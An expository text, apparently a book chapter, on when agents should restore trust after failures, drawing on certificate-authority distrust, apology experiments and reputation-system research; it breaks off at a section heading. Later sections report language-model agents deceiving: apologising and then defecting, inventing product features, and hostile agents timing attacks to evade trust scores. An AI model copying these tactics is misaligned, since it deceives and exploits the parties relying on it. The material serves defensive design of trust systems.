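Time and simple trials are not enough to end distrust when the doubt is whether an organisation keeps its promises. Browser makers face this problem with certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Each browser comes with a list of trusted authorities. If one of them issues a certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as a bank's website.

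In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the older certificate authorities. Google said several years of incident reports had eroded its confidence in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity. That spring, Entrust had issued thousands of certificates that lacked a required detail. The error was minor, but Entrust knowingly kept issuing them for a time and then missed the deadline for revoking them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also decided to stop trusting new Entrust certificates, noting that Entrust had promised to improve after similar incidents in 2020.

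Google took the same step in May 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress. In each case the broken commitments seem to have mattered more than the original faults, because a browser maker cannot watch an authority's daily work and has to rely on what the authority reports and promises to fix.

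Chrome kept accepting certificates that these authorities had issued before a cut-off date, so websites had time to find another supplier. A booking agent could similarly honour its existing reservations with a hotel while making no new ones.

A distrusted certificate authority has to apply again to regain trust, however much time has passed. It normally needs new cryptographic keys and goes through audits and public review like a newcomer. Mozilla set out its terms in 2016, after it found that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a security deadline and had concealed its purchase of another authority, StartCom. The two could reapply no earlier than June 2017, and first had to list and make the changes needed to prevent a repeat, have outside auditors confirm the changes and examine the security of their systems, and record every new certificate in public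 logs. StartCom tried to qualify, but announced in November 2017 that it would close. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in 2025.

### Time, trials and proof

Flap damping ends distrust after enough time has passed, a circuit breaker ends it after successful trials, and browser makers end it mainly when the party proves it has fixed the cause. Which approach makes sense depends on why the party failed.

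Time alone is evidence of recovery only if faults of that kind tend to clear up on their own. The partner in the earlier example has failed twice in a row and is 95% likely to be faulty. In each period, a faulty partner has a 20% chance of being repaired and a sound one has a 2% chance of breaking. If the agent waits, the probability of a fault falls to 61% after two periods and 16% after ten, but never below 9%, the figure for a stranger. Two successful trials bring it down to about 3%. Waiting is therefore slower than testing, and its main advantage is that the agent risks nothing in the meantime. It suits chance errors and temporary overloads, for which the suspension can be short, or can be skipped after a single slip.

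Trials work well when the distrust is about ability, because a party that cannot do the task will usually fail a realistic test of it. If the hotel's agent quoted out-of-date rates, the booking agent can ask it for ten quotes and check them with the front desk without booking anything. The trial can be shorter if the hotel shows that its agent now reads live rates. A few correct quotes on days when the rate has changed should then be enough.

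Bad faith is the hardest case because a cheat can wait out a suspension, or behave honestly in small trials to win back the chance of a large theft. The agent needs evidence that the motive has gone, such as a change of owner, or terms that leave nothing to gain from cheating, such as a fixed written price paid on departure. If the hotel offers neither and other hotels are available, the agent can reasonably stay away indefinitely, since it gives up very little.

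After a takeover, waiting is useless and may be dangerous, because an attacker can stay quiet for months. Trials are not much better, since the attacker can pass them with the hotel's own software. The agent needs proof that the hotel is back in control. It might call the hotel on a number it already had before the attack and ask it to confirm that it has closed the attacker's way in and replaced its passwords and keys. With that proof, the agent can restore most of its earlier trust at once, though it still has reason to think less of the hotel's security.

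Often the agent won't know the cause, so it can set a different condition for each permission. After a few correct quotes, it could let the hotel receive bookings that the traveller pays for at the end of the stay, but keep the hotel's access to the firm's card suspended until the hotel has explained the failure and shown what it changed.

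## Which apologies and repairs deserve weight?

While the booking agent decides whether to use the hotel again, the hotel will probably try to regain its trust sooner. It may apologise, explain, make promises, pay compensation, let in an auditor or fix the fault. A dishonest hotel can do most of these things too, so a repair is evidence of future good conduct only to the extent that a party that will behave well is more likely to offer it than one that won't.

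An agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight an apology or a payment deserves. Suppose the booking agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the hotel will bill correctly from now on. If 95% of the hotels that will bill correctly apologise, and so do 90% of those that won't, an apology raises that chance to only 51%. Silence would matter more, lowering it to 33%, because only 5% of the hotels that will bill correctly stay silent, compared with 10% of the others. If 80% of the hotels that will bill correctly would pay a large sum, but only 10% of the others would, payment raises the chance from 50% to 89%.

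An apology deserves weight for what it indicates about future conduct, so sincerity alone isn't enough. A hotel can be truly sorry and still send a wrong bill next month if it hasn't fixed its rate feed.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

An apology takes almost no effort to send, so a cheat has little reason to withhold one. It still helps by settling who was at fault, which is necessary for contrite tit-for-tat to end a feud. A written admission also helps the firm if the firm later disputes the charge, so a hotel that plans to fight the refund has some reason not to admit fault in writing.

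An explanation is just as easy to invent, but the agent can often check it. If the hotel blames out-of-date rates, other guests that month should have had wrong bills too, and some of the errors should have been in the guests' favour. The agent can ask to see those invoices with the names removed. If the hotel were lying, it would have to forge them.

A hotel's promise to "do better" is too vague to check, but if it promises to charge the confirmed rate and refund any difference within a day, the next bill will show whether it kept its word. Even a precise promise is weak evidence when the hotel makes it. It is useful mainly because a later breach is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

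### When compensation separates honest hotels from cheats

Suppose the hotel earns €40 from each of the firm's stays, and after each stay there is a 90% chance of another. If the booking agent comes back, an honest hotel can expect ten more stays, worth €400 in total. A dishonest hotel that plans to overcharge by €150 at the next stay would earn €190 from it and then lose the firm for good.

The agent now offers to return if the hotel first pays €250 on top of the €150 refund. The honest hotel accepts, because it gets €400 of business for €250. The cheat refuses, because it would pay €250 to make €190. Any payment between €190 and €400 would separate the two. The refund alone would not, because the cheat could recover it from the next stay.

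Compensation stops being a reliable signal if the cheat can steal enough afterwards. If the firm is about to prepay €5,000 for a conference, the cheat will pay €250 for a chance at the money. Asking for more doesn't help, because even if the conference raised the honest hotel's expected profit to €900, the hotel would pay no more than that, while the cheat would pay up to €5,000. With ordinary bookings, the signal fails once the cheat can take more than €400 at once, so prepaying a single €420 stay would be enough to defeat it. The agent can therefore rely on the payment as a signal only if it keeps its exposure low afterwards.

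The signal also fails when the relationship is short. If the chance of another stay is 70%, honest business is worth only €133, and the honest hotel also refuses to pay. So a refusal from a hotel that the firm rarely visits is poor evidence of bad faith.

Ho's *Apologies as Signals* (2012) models apologies among people who cannot directly see what kind of partner they have. In the model, people apologise more often in long relationships, early in a relationship, and when the partners are well matched. The hotel example fits the first result, since a long future makes the payment worthwhile. Apologising early also makes sense, because a single signal changes an opinion more when there is little other evidence.

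### Audits and fixes

An audit is good evidence if a hotel that was still cheating would risk being caught by it. The auditor has to choose which records to check, and should not depend on the hotel for future work. The audit must also cover the original fault, because a kitchen inspection is not evidence about billing. Browser makers can demand such audits from certificate authorities, but no hotel will pay for one to win back a €420 booking.

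Agents' claims may become easier to check. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which went public in November 2026, is developing cryptographic proofs that would let agents verify one another's claims without seeing confidential data. A hotel's agent might prove that its quotes come from the live booking system without revealing how many rooms are empty. CCTI expects such proofs to lead to agreements that agents could not otherwise reach, but this is still a hypothesis. A proof could also confirm that a figure came from the hotel's records even if someone had entered it falsely.

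A verifiable fix signals good intent and also changes what will happen next. An agent that now reads live rates can no longer quote last month's, whatever its owner intends. Likewise, if the hotel accepts payment on departure at a written rate, the booking agent no longer needs to know much about the hotel's motives.

### What people do with apologies and denials

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. In a filmed interview, a recruiter tells the candidate that her former employer's staff accuse her of understating a client's income on a tax return, either because she did not know the tax rules (a failure of competence) or on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either apologises and says it will not happen again, or denies it and blames office politics. In a second experiment,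 444 students also read a ruling by the accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, from 1 to 7.

| What the students knew | Competence, apology | Competence, denial | Integrity, apology | Integrity, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation only | 4.56 | 4.22 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Board found her guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
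| Board found her innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When people knew only about the accusation, apologising worked slightly better than denial after a failure of competence, but worse after a failure of integrity, by a little over half a standard deviation. In a pilot study, willingness to hire was about 5 before the accusation and fell to 3.26 (competence) or 2.00 (integrity) just after it, so both apology and denial recovered much of the loss but not all.

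Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes fail, so an admitted mistake is weak evidence about someone's ability. But most people think an honest person wouldn't falsify a tax return, so they treat admitting to it as strong evidence of dishonesty.

The students were surprisingly lenient towards a candidate who lied about her guilt. When the board found that she had misstated the income on purpose, the students rated her integrity at 2.63 if she had confessed and 2.72 if she had falsely denied it. They were much less willing to hire her if she had lied, but most other measures of trust barely differed. Kim and colleagues call this leniency irrational and warn that it gives guilty people a reason to deny what they did.

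### Promises, lies and money

The students in those experiments judged a stranger's misconduct on film, but the 262 participants in *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) experienced it themselves, with money at stake. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they kept their money.

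Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a message falsely promising to return $12. Before round 3, some received a promise that the partner would always return $9, some an apology, some both and some nothing. The table shows by how many percentage points each message on its own changed the chance of passing, compared with no messages. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated these effects, including the long-run ones, by fitting a model to the participants' choices.

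| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

The promise sped up recovery but did not change the final level of trust, because after a few good rounds the partner's conduct gave participants the same information. The apology had no significant effect in any of these rounds. It offered no explanation or compensation, and Schweitzer and colleagues point out that the apology in Kim and colleagues' study included a promise. The lies did lasting damage, even though the deceived participants saw the same run of fair returns as everyone else. They also made later promises less effective. In round 3, a promise raised passing by only about 7 points among people whose partner had already lied to them.

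Trust may recover less well in real relationships than it did here, because these participants kept seeing their partner's choices. A firm that stops booking a hotel no longer sees how the hotel bills.

In other experiments, words have had more effect. *Predictable and predictive emotions* reports that people who have broken a stranger's trust often regain it with promises and apologies that require little of them. Apologies that require a sacrifice seem more convincing still, since people judged them more sincere in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009).

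*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test, a nationwide field experiment on 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies, especially repeated ones, did worse than sending nothing. One possible reason is that an apology for lateness implies a promise to be on time, which the next late trip breaks.

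A coupon also makes the next trip cheaper, so a rider who returns has not necessarily regained any trust. It is a weaker signal than cash because it costs the company nothing if the customer stays away, and a cheating hotel could recover the discount through the next bill.

Repairs are similarly limited when a robot keeps failing. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained or promised to improve. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial was the least effective. How well a repair works also depends on the person's attitudes, according to a short review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

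### What carries over to an AI agent

Agents should also distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity, because honest parties make mistakes far more often than they commit fraud. But agents should not copy the students' preference for denial over confession. Guilty and innocent parties both deny fraud, so a denial alone is weak evidence. If records later disprove the denial, the agent should count the lie as a second violation, because otherwise a guilty hotel risks nothing by lying.

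For an AI agent too, a counterpart's conduct should come to count for more than its promises, since each correct bill adds evidence that the promise doesn't. But the 58-point jump after a promise would be reckless for an agent with much to lose. The partner had just kept all the money twice, and only the experimenters' script guaranteed that it would honor the promise.

The effect of lying applies partly to AI agents, because a lie suggests that the violation was deliberate and makes later messages less believable. But some of the lasting 37-point gap may have come from anger, and the experiment can't separate anger from reasoned distrust. Annoyance at a repeated apology and warmth towards a remorseful one are more clearly matters of human feeling. An agent has no reason to copy those reactions, though a language model trained on human writing may have picked them up.

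### When language models apologise

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested how well language models' apologies predict their later behavior. They paired each of four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a copy of itself. At the start of each trial, they told both agents how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had just ended. Scores were penalties, so an agent that defected against a cooperator got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

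Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's answers, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round, and the trial ended. The study produced 8,640 records. In 480 of them, the agents knew only the latest outcome, and in 7,680 they also read an invented history of the round before, including who had apologised. In the other 480, an agent that apologised could also compensate the other agent by taking over some of that agent's penalty points.

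GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and seldom when they had not. Claude's apologies depended heavily on the invented history. After exploiting the other agent, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but in 23% if Claude alone had apologised. Mistral apologised slightly more often after being exploited than after exploiting the other agent.

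The table covers trials in which an agent defected against a cooperator and then apologised. The first two columns of figures come from trials without a payment option, and the last two come only from trials in which the agent paid.

| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Wronged agent cooperated | Paid when it could | Apologiser cooperated after paying | Wronged agent cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
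| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always followed an apology with cooperation, but the agents they had wronged were far less ready to cooperate. The wronged agents lost little by being cautious in a game with one round left. Over many rounds, the same caution could restart a feud that the other side was trying to end.

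Judging how much weight an apology deserves also requires looking at trials without one. Claude cooperated in 73% of trials after apologising for its own defection but in only 41% when it did not apologise, so its apology predicted more cooperation. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49% of trials with an apology and 94% without, so an apology there predicted less cooperation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so regularly for their own defections that there are almost no trials without an apology for comparison. These differences between models are hard to use in practice, because a booking agent, for example, usually doesn't know which model writes the hotel's messages, and the hotel can change models at any time.

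After being exploited, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials in which it had no history to read, although it had done nothing wrong, and then defected in every one. It did the same in the 30 trials with a payment option, where it also wrote of rebuilding trust, paid nothing, and proposed that both agents choose Option A, which was defection. In 21 of those payment-option trials, the other agent cooperated and lost out.

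This may be confusion, though it looks like a trick. Claude also sometimes described Option A as the cooperative choice, and in one trial it proposed that both players choose Option A, spent two points, and then defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish persuasion from a misreading of the rules.

### Did the payments mean anything?

Payment did not clearly distinguish the apologies that the agent would honour from those it would not in any of the four models. Gemini cooperated after all 22 of its unpaid apologies and all 8 of its paid ones. GPT-5.5 and Mistral had only one unpaid apology between them, from GPT-5.5, which left little to compare. Claude cooperated after 5 of its 14 paid apologies and at least 9 of its 16 unpaid ones. Payment size was no better a guide, since Claude paid slightly more on average than Mistral (3.7 points against 3.5) but cooperated less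 often afterwards.

Payment may have influenced the agents that received it. The wronged agent defected in 18 of 22 trials after Gemini apologized without paying, but cooperated in all eight trials after Gemini apologized and paid. However, Gemini chose when to pay, and eight trials is a small sample.

These results don't refute the reasoning about the €250 payment, which works as a signal because the hotel gives up real money in the hope of a long relationship. The agents in the experiment gave up points from a round that was already over, and the trial ended after one more move, so they had no such relationship to gain.

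The apology results are also limited because each model met only copies of itself, so we can't tell from them how Gemini would treat an apology from Mistral. The agents didn't choose to defect, but only read that they had. They did choose whether to apologise and pay, so the figures are correlations and don't establish what effect an apology has.

### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

Language models can also separate words from conduct when they receive an apology. Sun and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Persona Vectors in Games*, using Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They recorded the model's internal activity while it gave forgiving and unforgiving answers, then calculated the average difference. Adding that difference to the model's activity as it wrote pushed it towards forgiveness without changing its instructions.

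Several of their test cases involved repair. In two, the model could send up to $100 to a partner that had earlier returned nothing, and the partner had apologised in only one of them. Two more used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that had defected and then either apologised or cooperated for two rounds to show that it wanted to rebuild trust.

With the push, another language model rated the model's answers as more forgiving. But when the model could send money, it acted less forgivingly as the push grew stronger. It wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a careful first step. Sending a small sum is a sensible way to put a partner that has cheated on probation, but anyone who judged the model by its words would have expected it to send more.

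The gap also appeared when the model was at fault. In another game, it had cost a partner $100 and could choose how much to repay. A strong push towards altruism tripled its altruism rating but raised the repayment by only 50%. Sun and Zhang tested only one small model, and the strongest pushes made its answers less coherent.

### Why a fluent apology is weak evidence

Before language models, a thoughtful letter of apology from a hotel at least showed that someone there had spent time on the problem. A model can now write one in seconds for every guest, whatever the hotel intends to do next. The hotel may have instructed the model to apologise to anyone who complains, in which case a missing apology would suggest only a technical fault.

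The program that apologises may also have no control over what went wrong. The hotel's agent can promise correct bills while the front desk sets the charges, and if it keeps no memory between conversations, it will have no record of the promise next month. The booking agent should therefore ignore the apology's tone and look for claims it can check or commitments it can hold the hotel to. For example, "we have refunded €150, and our agent now reads live rates" gives it two claims to verify.

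## How can a dishonest counterpart exploit the rules for regaining trust?

If a rule lets a party regain trust, a dishonest party can work out when it will next be trusted. *Strategic repair* means rebuilding trust in order to betray it again at a profit. It requires only a run of good conduct that costs less than the next betrayal brings in, without any false apology or forged invoice. A cheat that can change its name has more options, but a hotel that keeps the same name can already do a lot of damage.

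### What a clean record costs a cheat

Suppose a firm uses the same hotel every week. Its booking agent scores the hotel with the rule that Nipu and colleagues use, which divides the success count by the sum of the success and failure counts, with a forgetting factor of 0.9. If the score is at least 0.95, the agent prepays €420 for the stay. Otherwise the traveller pays on departure. The owner knows how the agent decides, keeps every prepayment without providing a room, and honours every booking that is paid on departure.

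In a long record, the unweighted counts add up to 10. Just after a theft, the failure count is about 1.4 (1 for the new theft and about 0.4 left over from older ones), so the score is about 0.86. Each honest stay cuts the failure count by 10%. After ten or eleven, the count is down to 0.5, the score is back at 0.95, and the agent prepays again. The owner can repeat this indefinitely, stealing four or five times a year at one booking a week.

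This pays if the honest stays cost the owner less than the theft brings in. If the owner loses €20 on each honest stay, perhaps by buying a room from a competitor, ten or eleven stays cost €200 to €220 and the theft brings in €420. If honest stays are profitable, rebuilding trust costs the owner nothing, and any theft is worthwhile as long as the agent keeps booking.

Giving failures more weight lengthens the cycle. The last column of the table shows the effect on an honest hotel that gets 3% of its bookings wrong by accident.

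| Failure weight | Honest stays per theft | Cost of those stays at €20 each | Owner's net result per €420 theft | Time an honest hotel spends below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or 11 | €200–220 | gains €200–220 | at least 19% |
| 3 | 18 or 19 | €360–380 | gains €40–60 | at least 40% |
| 10 | 29 | €580 | loses €160 | at least 57% |

Giving each failure a weight of 10 makes stealing €420 unprofitable, but the owner can still profit by waiting for a prepayment of more than €580. Doubling the weight never adds more than seven honest stays between thefts, because the weight of old failures decays exponentially. Heavier weights also keep an honest hotel below the trust threshold much of the time, while the cheat times its good conduct to be above the threshold when a prepayment is due.

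Removing the forgetting factor doesn't end the cycle either. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a party can cheat in cycles forever against REGRET, FIRE, models based on the Beta formula (such as TRAVOS), and an earlier model by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh. The plain Beta score is roughly the share of honest acts, so a threshold of 0.95 allows one betrayal for every 19 honest acts. Against the Beta models and REGRET, the cheat doesn't need to know the model's settings.

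Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, makes each cycle longer than the last, because every betrayal reduces how much later successes raise trust and increases how much later failures lower it. For example, suppose a success at first closes 10% of the gap to full trust, a failure has a weight of 0.2, and each betrayal moves that weight a tenth of the way towards its maximum of 1. The cheat needs 4 honest acts to recover from its first betrayal, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four. But an honest hotel that makes mistakes needs just as many successes to recover. After its sixth mistake it would need about 160 good bookings in a row, and if it gets one booking in 100 wrong, it has about a one-in-five chance of achieving that.

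### Other ways to spend trust

A cheat can also be honest in some dealings and not in others. It might build a good record by honouring dozens of €20 deals, which costs much less than building the same record on large deals, and then steal a €5,000 prepayment. Or it might behave well in one kind of task and badly in another. For example, a hotel's agent could earn a high overall score by quoting rates accurately, then use that score to get a traveller's passport number and sell it.

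The simplest way to exploit the rules is to behave well for a long time and then cheat once on something large. A track record barely helps detect this, because a patient cheat and an honest party behave identically until the betrayal. If 2% of hotels are waiting to cheat on a payment above €5,000, the chance that a given hotel is one of them is still at least 2% after 200 perfect small bookings. It may be slightly higher, because careless hotels will have made mistakes and been ruled out.

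A party that plans to leave has no reason to protect its reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. This is what we would expect if some sellers were exploiting their good reputations before leaving, though others may have been running a failing business badly.

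### Tests in simulated markets and networks

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested these ideas in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed a cheating strategy. Sellers earned 25% of the price on an honest sale. Buyers paid first, learned only 14 days later whether a seller had cheated them, and always reported truthfully.

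In one strategy, sellers delivered cheap goods, cheated on expensive ones, and kept their ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. The table shows what cheating sellers earned in the second half of a 1,000-day run, as a percentage of an honest seller's profit.

| Trust model | Random cheats | Honest on small sales, dishonest on large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (own experience only) | 122% | 146% |
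| Beta reputation system | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% |

Three of the models made random cheating clearly less profitable than honesty but failed against planned cheating. Of those three, TRAVOS had the best result against random cheating and the worst against planned cheating. Kerr and Cohen suggest that this is partly because a buyer using TRAVOS stops consulting witnesses once it has enough experience of its own, so it misses their warnings when a seller starts cheating.

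Basic Trunits, an earlier design by the same researchers, did much better. It requires a seller to lock up "trust units" in proportion to the price of each sale, and the seller loses them if it cheats. The study's other strategies involved opening new accounts, and several of them also defeated Basic Trunits.

The market was a hard test because two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest. It was easy in other ways, because no buyer lied and Kerr and Cohen guessed at the cheats' settings without trying to optimise them.

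*TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) addresses cheats that alternate between good and bad conduct. Its trust score adds together a party's current rating, the party's average rating over a fixed number of past intervals, and a term for sudden change that counts drops more than rises. With one of the paper's settings, the score of a party with a perfect history falls to 0.7 as soon as it starts cheating in every deal. Without the term for sudden change, the score would fall only to 0.9.

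In one simulation of 1,024 networked computers, some switched between good and bad conduct every ten intervals. A cheat's net loss was measured as the average amount by which its actual conduct was better than its trust score. A cheat loses when it behaves well before its score has risen, and regains some of that loss when it behaves badly while its score is still high. With memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals, the net losses were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The longest memory made the loss almost five times as large as the shortest did, although that setting also gave history slightly more weight. Under a simple score without these protections, the loss was close to zero.

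A cheat that knows how many intervals the memory covers can time its switches between good and bad behavior to match. With a memory of ten intervals, a computer that had behaved badly for 100 could clear its record by behaving well for ten. To counter this, Srivatsa and colleagues proposed "fading memories", which store recent intervals in detail and older ones as averages over longer and longer periods. Eight stored numbers can then cover about 256 intervals. Clearing a record therefore takes longer, but a party can still do it by behaving well for that whole period.

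### Agents built on language models

Recent defences for language-model agents have the same weakness. DynaTrust, the failure-weighted system from Li and colleagues, removes an agent when its score falls below 0.3. It blocked 92.4% of attacks by agents that behaved well until triggered, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. Removing an agent after one failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks.

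In one 100-turn trial, however, a hostile agent mixed attacks with normal work. Its score dropped after each attack and partly recovered in between, and DynaTrust did not remove it until turn 69. This agent attacked whenever it was triggered and did not try to protect its score. An agent that knew the rule could have stayed indefinitely, because if failures count ten times as much as successes, five honest acts per attack keep the score above 0.3. As a second defence, DynaTrust has other agents vote on whether to block each suspicious instruction, whatever the sender's score.

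Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent that remained cooperative but began to state falsehoods confidently. Its reliability on facts fell from about 90% to 30%, while its behaviour towards others stayed 93% reliable. A system that tracked only behaviour would have missed the change. Their system tracked facts and behaviour separately, and it withdrew a risky permission after 3.1 steps on average. But by their formula, the factual score would have fallen only from 0.75 to about 0.7 in that time. Honest agents must therefore already have been close to losing the permission, and a short run of bad luck could have been enough for them to lose it.

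Language models can cheat without a long-term plan. Yang and colleagues found that models writing product listings under competitive pressure invented product features in 63 to 80% of listings, even when told to be honest. The models lied much less when lying reduced their sales and the researchers prompted them, after each fall in a seller's rating, to reconsider what might have caused it. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt was not enough to produce the same self-correcting reasoning. So a penalty that would deter a calculating seller may not deter a language model that doesn't connect the penalty with its own conduct.

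### Why reputations wear out and return

Economic theory suggests that even perfect reasoning would not solve the problem. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived party that deals with a series of short-lived ones, who can see its past results but not its actions.

In one example, applied here to a hotel, the hotel earns 2 if it bills a trusting customer honestly and 3 if it overcharges them. If customers are wary, it earns 0 from honesty and 1 from overcharging. Some bills are wrong by accident, so a wrong bill doesn't prove dishonesty. Customers think the hotel may be committed to honesty whatever the payoff.

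A self-interested hotel must overcharge at least some of the time. If customers expected even a self-interested hotel to be honest every time, they would treat each wrong bill as an accident and think no less of the hotel, so it would have no reason to be honest. After a long good record, one more wrong bill hardly changes anyone's opinion, so each small fraud seems to do the hotel almost no harm. But the frauds add up, and customers eventually learn that the hotel is self-interested. In the long run, a party can keep a reputation only for conduct that would be in its interest anyway. Earlier on, a reputation still has value, and a patient hotel can earn close to 2 per customer on average.

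This result assumes that the public record is never lost and that the hotel never changes. The first assumption fails if an agent forgets old evidence, and the second fails if the hotel changes owners. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing uncertainty about what the party is like.

In *Public trust and government betrayal*, Phelan (2006) models a government that is either trustworthy or opportunistic. Occasionally one kind replaces the other without the public seeing it. Households can't tell which kind they have unless it seizes their output, which only the opportunistic kind would do.

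The same reasoning applies to a hotel whose customers will prepay if the chance of theft is at most 10%. In each period, a dishonest owner has a 5% chance of selling to an honest one, and an honest owner has a 1% chance of selling to a dishonest one. Just after a theft, customers think there is a 5% chance that the owner is honest. Their estimate rises with each period without another theft, reaching 34% after five periods, 69% after ten and 94% after 13.

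At first, a dishonest owner steals with a probability of about 10.5% per period. This probability rises to 69% as customers become more confident, and once their confidence passes 90%, the owner always steals. More customers also prepay as the good record grows, so a later theft takes more.

Dishonest owners repeatedly rob the customers in this model, even though the customers reason perfectly. Prepaying still does not leave customers worse off on average, because they follow Coleman's rule for placing trust and prepay only when the likely gain covers the risk. The rule protects them even though they never learn the owner's intentions in advance.

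### What the defences cost honest parties

A cheat can build a good record on small deals and then steal on a large one, and the natural answer is to weight evidence by value. *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes a system for file-sharing networks, PeerTrust, which has a factor that separates critical transactions from less critical ones. Suppose a hotel honours 20 bookings worth €20 each and then steals €420. It has behaved well 95% of the time if every transaction counts equally, but only 49% if transactions are weighted by value. To keep the weighted figure at 95%, the hotel would have to provide €7,980 of honest service for each €420 theft.

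That is still profitable if the honest service costs the hotel less than about 5% of its value, and it costs nothing if the service makes a profit. Honest parties bear a burden, because a small guesthouse with hundreds of satisfied guests can hardly qualify for one large booking, and a single accident on a large booking can outweigh years of small ones. Basic Trunits has another gap, because a seller with steady sales keeps earning trust units that it doesn't need for its normal business and can use the surplus to cheat without hurting that business.

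Keeping a separate record for each kind of task stops a hotel from using accurate quotes to gain access to a passport number. But it also leaves less evidence in each record, so an honest hotel has to prove itself from the beginning in each new kind of task. Only good conduct and honest mistakes should be recorded separately, because proof of bad faith still counts against the hotel in every kind of task.

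The ten-booking cycle is easy to exploit because the agent forgets old violations, so an agent can exempt serious betrayals from forgetting. It would forget an old billing mistake but keep a permanent note that the hotel once stole a prepayment, and never prepay that hotel again without new safeguards. A cheat could then commit only one large theft under its own name. But a permanent note is unfair to a hotel that the agent blamed wrongly or that has since changed hands. Such notes therefore make sense only for acts that honest parties almost never commit, and the hotel needs a way to get them corrected.

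Checks work better if the hotel can't predict them. Suppose the hotel gains €150 by overcharging, but if caught it must refund the money and loses future business worth €400. If the agent checks a share q of bills at random, cheating pays only while (1 − q) × 150 is greater than q × 400, so checking 28% of bills is enough to deter it. If the agent instead checks every bill for the first ten stays and none after that, the hotel can overcharge from the eleventh stay on without being caught.

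At €5 a check, random checking costs the firm €1.40 per stay, however honest the hotel is. The agent must also keep the rate up as trust grows, because a patient cheat could build a long record of good conduct to escape scrutiny. If a hotel expects only one more €40 stay, the agent would have to check 79% of bills. If the hotel is about to close, it has no future business to lose, so only guaranteed detection or a separate penalty would deter it.

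### Deposits

A deposit can supply that penalty. The hotel places money with a third party before the stay and forfeits it if the guest proves misconduct. The deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of proof. If overcharging brings in €150 and guests can prove one case in three, the deposit must exceed €450. Because the third party holds the money until after the stay, the deposit deters even a hotel that is about to close.

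Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a simulated market where both buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. They exploited the market by misdescribing their goods when only ratings restrained them. In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, and buyers could pay a small fee to have the claim checked. If the claim was false, the buyer received the deposit. Deception fell and the market as a whole did better, even when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure.

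Unlike the checks in that simulation, real checks are sometimes wrong. If 1% of honest stays led to a wrongful forfeit, a €450 deposit would cost an honest hotel €4.50 per stay, out of a profit of perhaps €40. A hotel with 100 open bookings would also have €45,000 tied up in deposits, which a chain could afford more easily than a guesthouse. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose automatic forfeits for language-model agents based on digitally signed records, but a signed record can still be false.

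### Limiting what a betrayal can take

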